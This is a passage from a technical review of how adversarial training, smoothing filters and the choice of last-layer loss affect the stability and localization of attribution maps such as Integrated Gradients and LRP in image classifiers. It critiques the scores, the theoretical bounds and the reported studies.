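Part of the trade-off may come from the formula, which divides the change in the attributions by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits change less when the input changes, which raises the score. If noise changes the attributions by 20% in two networks but changes the logits by 0.5 in one and 0.4 in the other, the scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the second network looks less stable even though its attributions changed by the same amount. The numerator can also raise the score, because it divides each feature's change by that feature's attribution.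 A sparse map has many attributions close to zero, where a tiny change is a large percentage. Reporting the change in the attributions and the change in the logits separately would show whether the maps themselves became less stable.

The ROAD scores do not establish that adversarial training makes attributions more faithful either. The IG score on ImageNette rose from 0.33 to 0.40, but a network more sensitive to missing pixels would also show a larger drop, even with an equally good map. Removing random pixels from each network's inputs would have provided a reference. Comparisons within a network are safer, and IG scored higher than the gradient in all nine.

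### What the theory says about IG's stability

Bhusal and colleagues motivate smoothing with a bound for a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. If a small change turns the input $x$ into $\tilde{x}$, and the baseline $x'$ stays fixed, then

$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x}) - \mathrm{IG}(x) \rVert \le \Big( \sup |H'|\, \lVert w \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup |H''|\, \lVert w \rVert^2\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \Big) \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert$$

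Here $\sup$ means the largest value the slope $H'$ or the curvature $H''$ can take. IG in this model is the difference between input and baseline, multiplied by the weights and by the average slope along the path. Changing the input changes both the difference and the average slope, which gives the two terms. The factor of ½ arises because a point at fraction $\alpha$ of the path moves only $\alpha$ times as far as the input, and $\alpha$ averages ½.

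For example, let $H$ be the sigmoid, whose slope is at most 0.25 and whose curvature is at most about 0.096. If the weight vector has length 2 and the baseline is at distance 3, the bracket is 0.50 + 0.58 = 1.08, so moving the input by 0.1 changes the attributions by at most 0.108. The bound for the gradient has only a curvature term, $\sup|H''|\,\lVert w \rVert^2$, and is 0.038 for the same move. The two bounds are in different units, so the smaller one does not mean that the gradient is more stable than IG.

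The bound explains why a regime that reduces weights or curvature could stabilize attributions, and why a distant baseline could make IG less stable. It does not predict the results in the table, because a ReLU has a sharp corner where the curvature is not finite, and the trained networks have many layers. The bound also limits the absolute change in the attributions, while relative output stability measures a percentage change.

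### How far the results can be trusted

The study reports one value per regime for each dataset and method, and does not mention repeating the training with other seeds. The differences it reports between regimes therefore include an unknown amount of retraining noise. The rise in sparsity is the most credible result because it is large on two datasets, appears on all three and agrees with the earlier experiments of Chalasani and colleagues. If the regime had no effect, all three datasets would still show a rise by chance one time in eight.

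IG's output stability scores on ImageNette (5.56, 5.60 and 5.57) differ too little to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the paper gives two scores for IG on the smoothed network, 4.36 in its main results and 4.16 in a later comparison of filters. The ordinary network scored 4.25, so the smoothed network is less stable by the first score and more stable by the second. Whether it is a misprint or variation between measurements, the 0.20 difference between the two scores is almost as large as the effect of adversarial training (0.23).

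Filters other than the Gaussian did not always help. On Fashion-MNIST, mean and median filters gave IG scores of 10.18 and 11.94, worse than the 9.19 of adversarial training alone. On ImageNette, they gave 5.03 and 5.08, better than ordinary training. All regimes used the same training settings, but on ImageNette the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so some models may have trained for longer than others.

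Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps of 20 images on a five-point scale. The students did not see which network had produced each map.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
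| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The differences in the ratings were highly significant, but the ratings measured plausibility, and only for the gradient. The students also put more trust in the classifications of the adversarially trained networks, even though these networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets used in the study.

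### Changing only the last layer

A training regime can change attributions a great deal even when it changes only a small part of the network. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze networks that had been pre-trained in different ways and trained only a new classification layer on top, using either cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, compares the softmax probabilities with the correct class, while binary cross-entropy treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question.

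Adding the same amount to every logit leaves softmax probabilities unchanged, so cross-entropy does not determine this amount. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and the only other class has a logit of −2. Cross-entropy is 0.018, and it stays at 0.018 if both logits rise by 3. Binary cross-entropy rises from 0.25 to 1.32, because the wrong class now has a positive logit, which counts as a "yes".

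Adding the same vector to the weights of every class also adds the same amount to every logit, but this amount depends on the image and affects the attributions. Gairola and colleagues built two classification layers that give identical probabilities for every image. On the grid test, which measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct photograph, LRP maps scored 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

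They then trained the layers normally. Four of the ResNet-50s below had learned without class labels. DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL had learned from images alone (self-supervised learning), and CLIP had learned from images with captions. The table gives grid scores in percent.

| Frozen ResNet-50 | Attribution method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | LRP | 52 | 92 |
| MoCo v2 | LRP | 50 | 80 |
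| BYOL | LRP | 48 | 66 |
| CLIP | LRP | 19 | 51 |
| Trained with labels | LRP | 9 | 32 |
| Trained with labels | IG | 14 | 28 |
| Trained with labels | Gradient times input | 10 | 18 |
| Trained with labels | Grad-CAM | 16 | 42 |

The loss hardly affected accuracy, which for the network trained with labels was 75.5% with cross-entropy and 75.6% with binary cross-entropy. IG and LIME also improved on the self-supervised networks, but gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not do so consistently. On vision transformers, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the method and the pre-training.

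Rollout, one of the transformer methods, multiplies the network's attention matrices and does not use the classification layer, as the paper describes it. With a frozen network, Rollout's maps should be identical under both losses, but its scores rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points. A different selection of test images or a modified version of the method could explain the rise. Until the cause is clear, gains of a few points on the transformers are weak evidence for an effect of the loss.

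Better localization did not always come with better results on other tests. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, ordinary ResNet-50s trained with binary cross-entropy did consistently better with LRP, but results for the other methods were mixed. The Gini index of IG maps did not change. Localization also improved much less on ordinary photographs than on grids. For one transformer trained with labels, a gradient-based method improved by 15.7 points on the grid test, but the share of its positive attribution inside the object's box rose only from 71.0% to 72.1%.

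A logit means something different under each loss, so explaining the logit in both cases does not explain quite the same output. A fairer comparison would subtract the average logit, as described earlier. With IG, the two constructed layers would then get identical maps. If this correction removed most of the gain, the gain would have come mainly from an arbitrary part of the logit rather than from the evidence that separates the classes.

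Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the last layer is trained matters more than how the rest of the network was trained. Their LRP results support this for the three self-supervised networks under cross-entropy, which scored between 48% and 52%, but not in general. CLIP scored 33 points below DINO with cross-entropy and 41 points below with binary cross-entropy, and both gaps are as large as the effect of changing the loss.

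Using a more complex classifier on top of the frozen network had mixed effects. Three layers of B-cos units, which encourage weights to align with their inputs, raised IG's grid score from 70% to 89% for DINO and from 83% to 85% for BYOL. Ordinary layers improved accuracy but generally lowered grid scores on ImageNet.

### Fine-tuned, distilled and language models

In a small experiment in the skin-lesion study, researchers fine-tuned an adversarially trained network with ordinary training at a low learning rate, unfreezing more and more of its layers. Fine-tuning the last layers reduced the noise in the gradient maps, which suggests the robust early layers were enough to keep the maps clean. The evidence is a few example images, with no scores and no repeated runs.

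None of the studies in this section compares a language model before and after fine-tuning, or a distilled model (a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one) with its original. The results on adversarial training do not transfer directly to text, because words can only be replaced, not changed slightly as pixels can. An adversary can change word embeddings slightly, but the altered vectors may not match any word.

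The argument about softmax does apply to language models. A language model trained with cross-entropy, or one distilled to match the original model's probabilities, can add the same amount to the logit of every next token without changing its loss. Explaining the difference between the logits of two tokens, such as "yes" and "no", removes this arbitrary amount.
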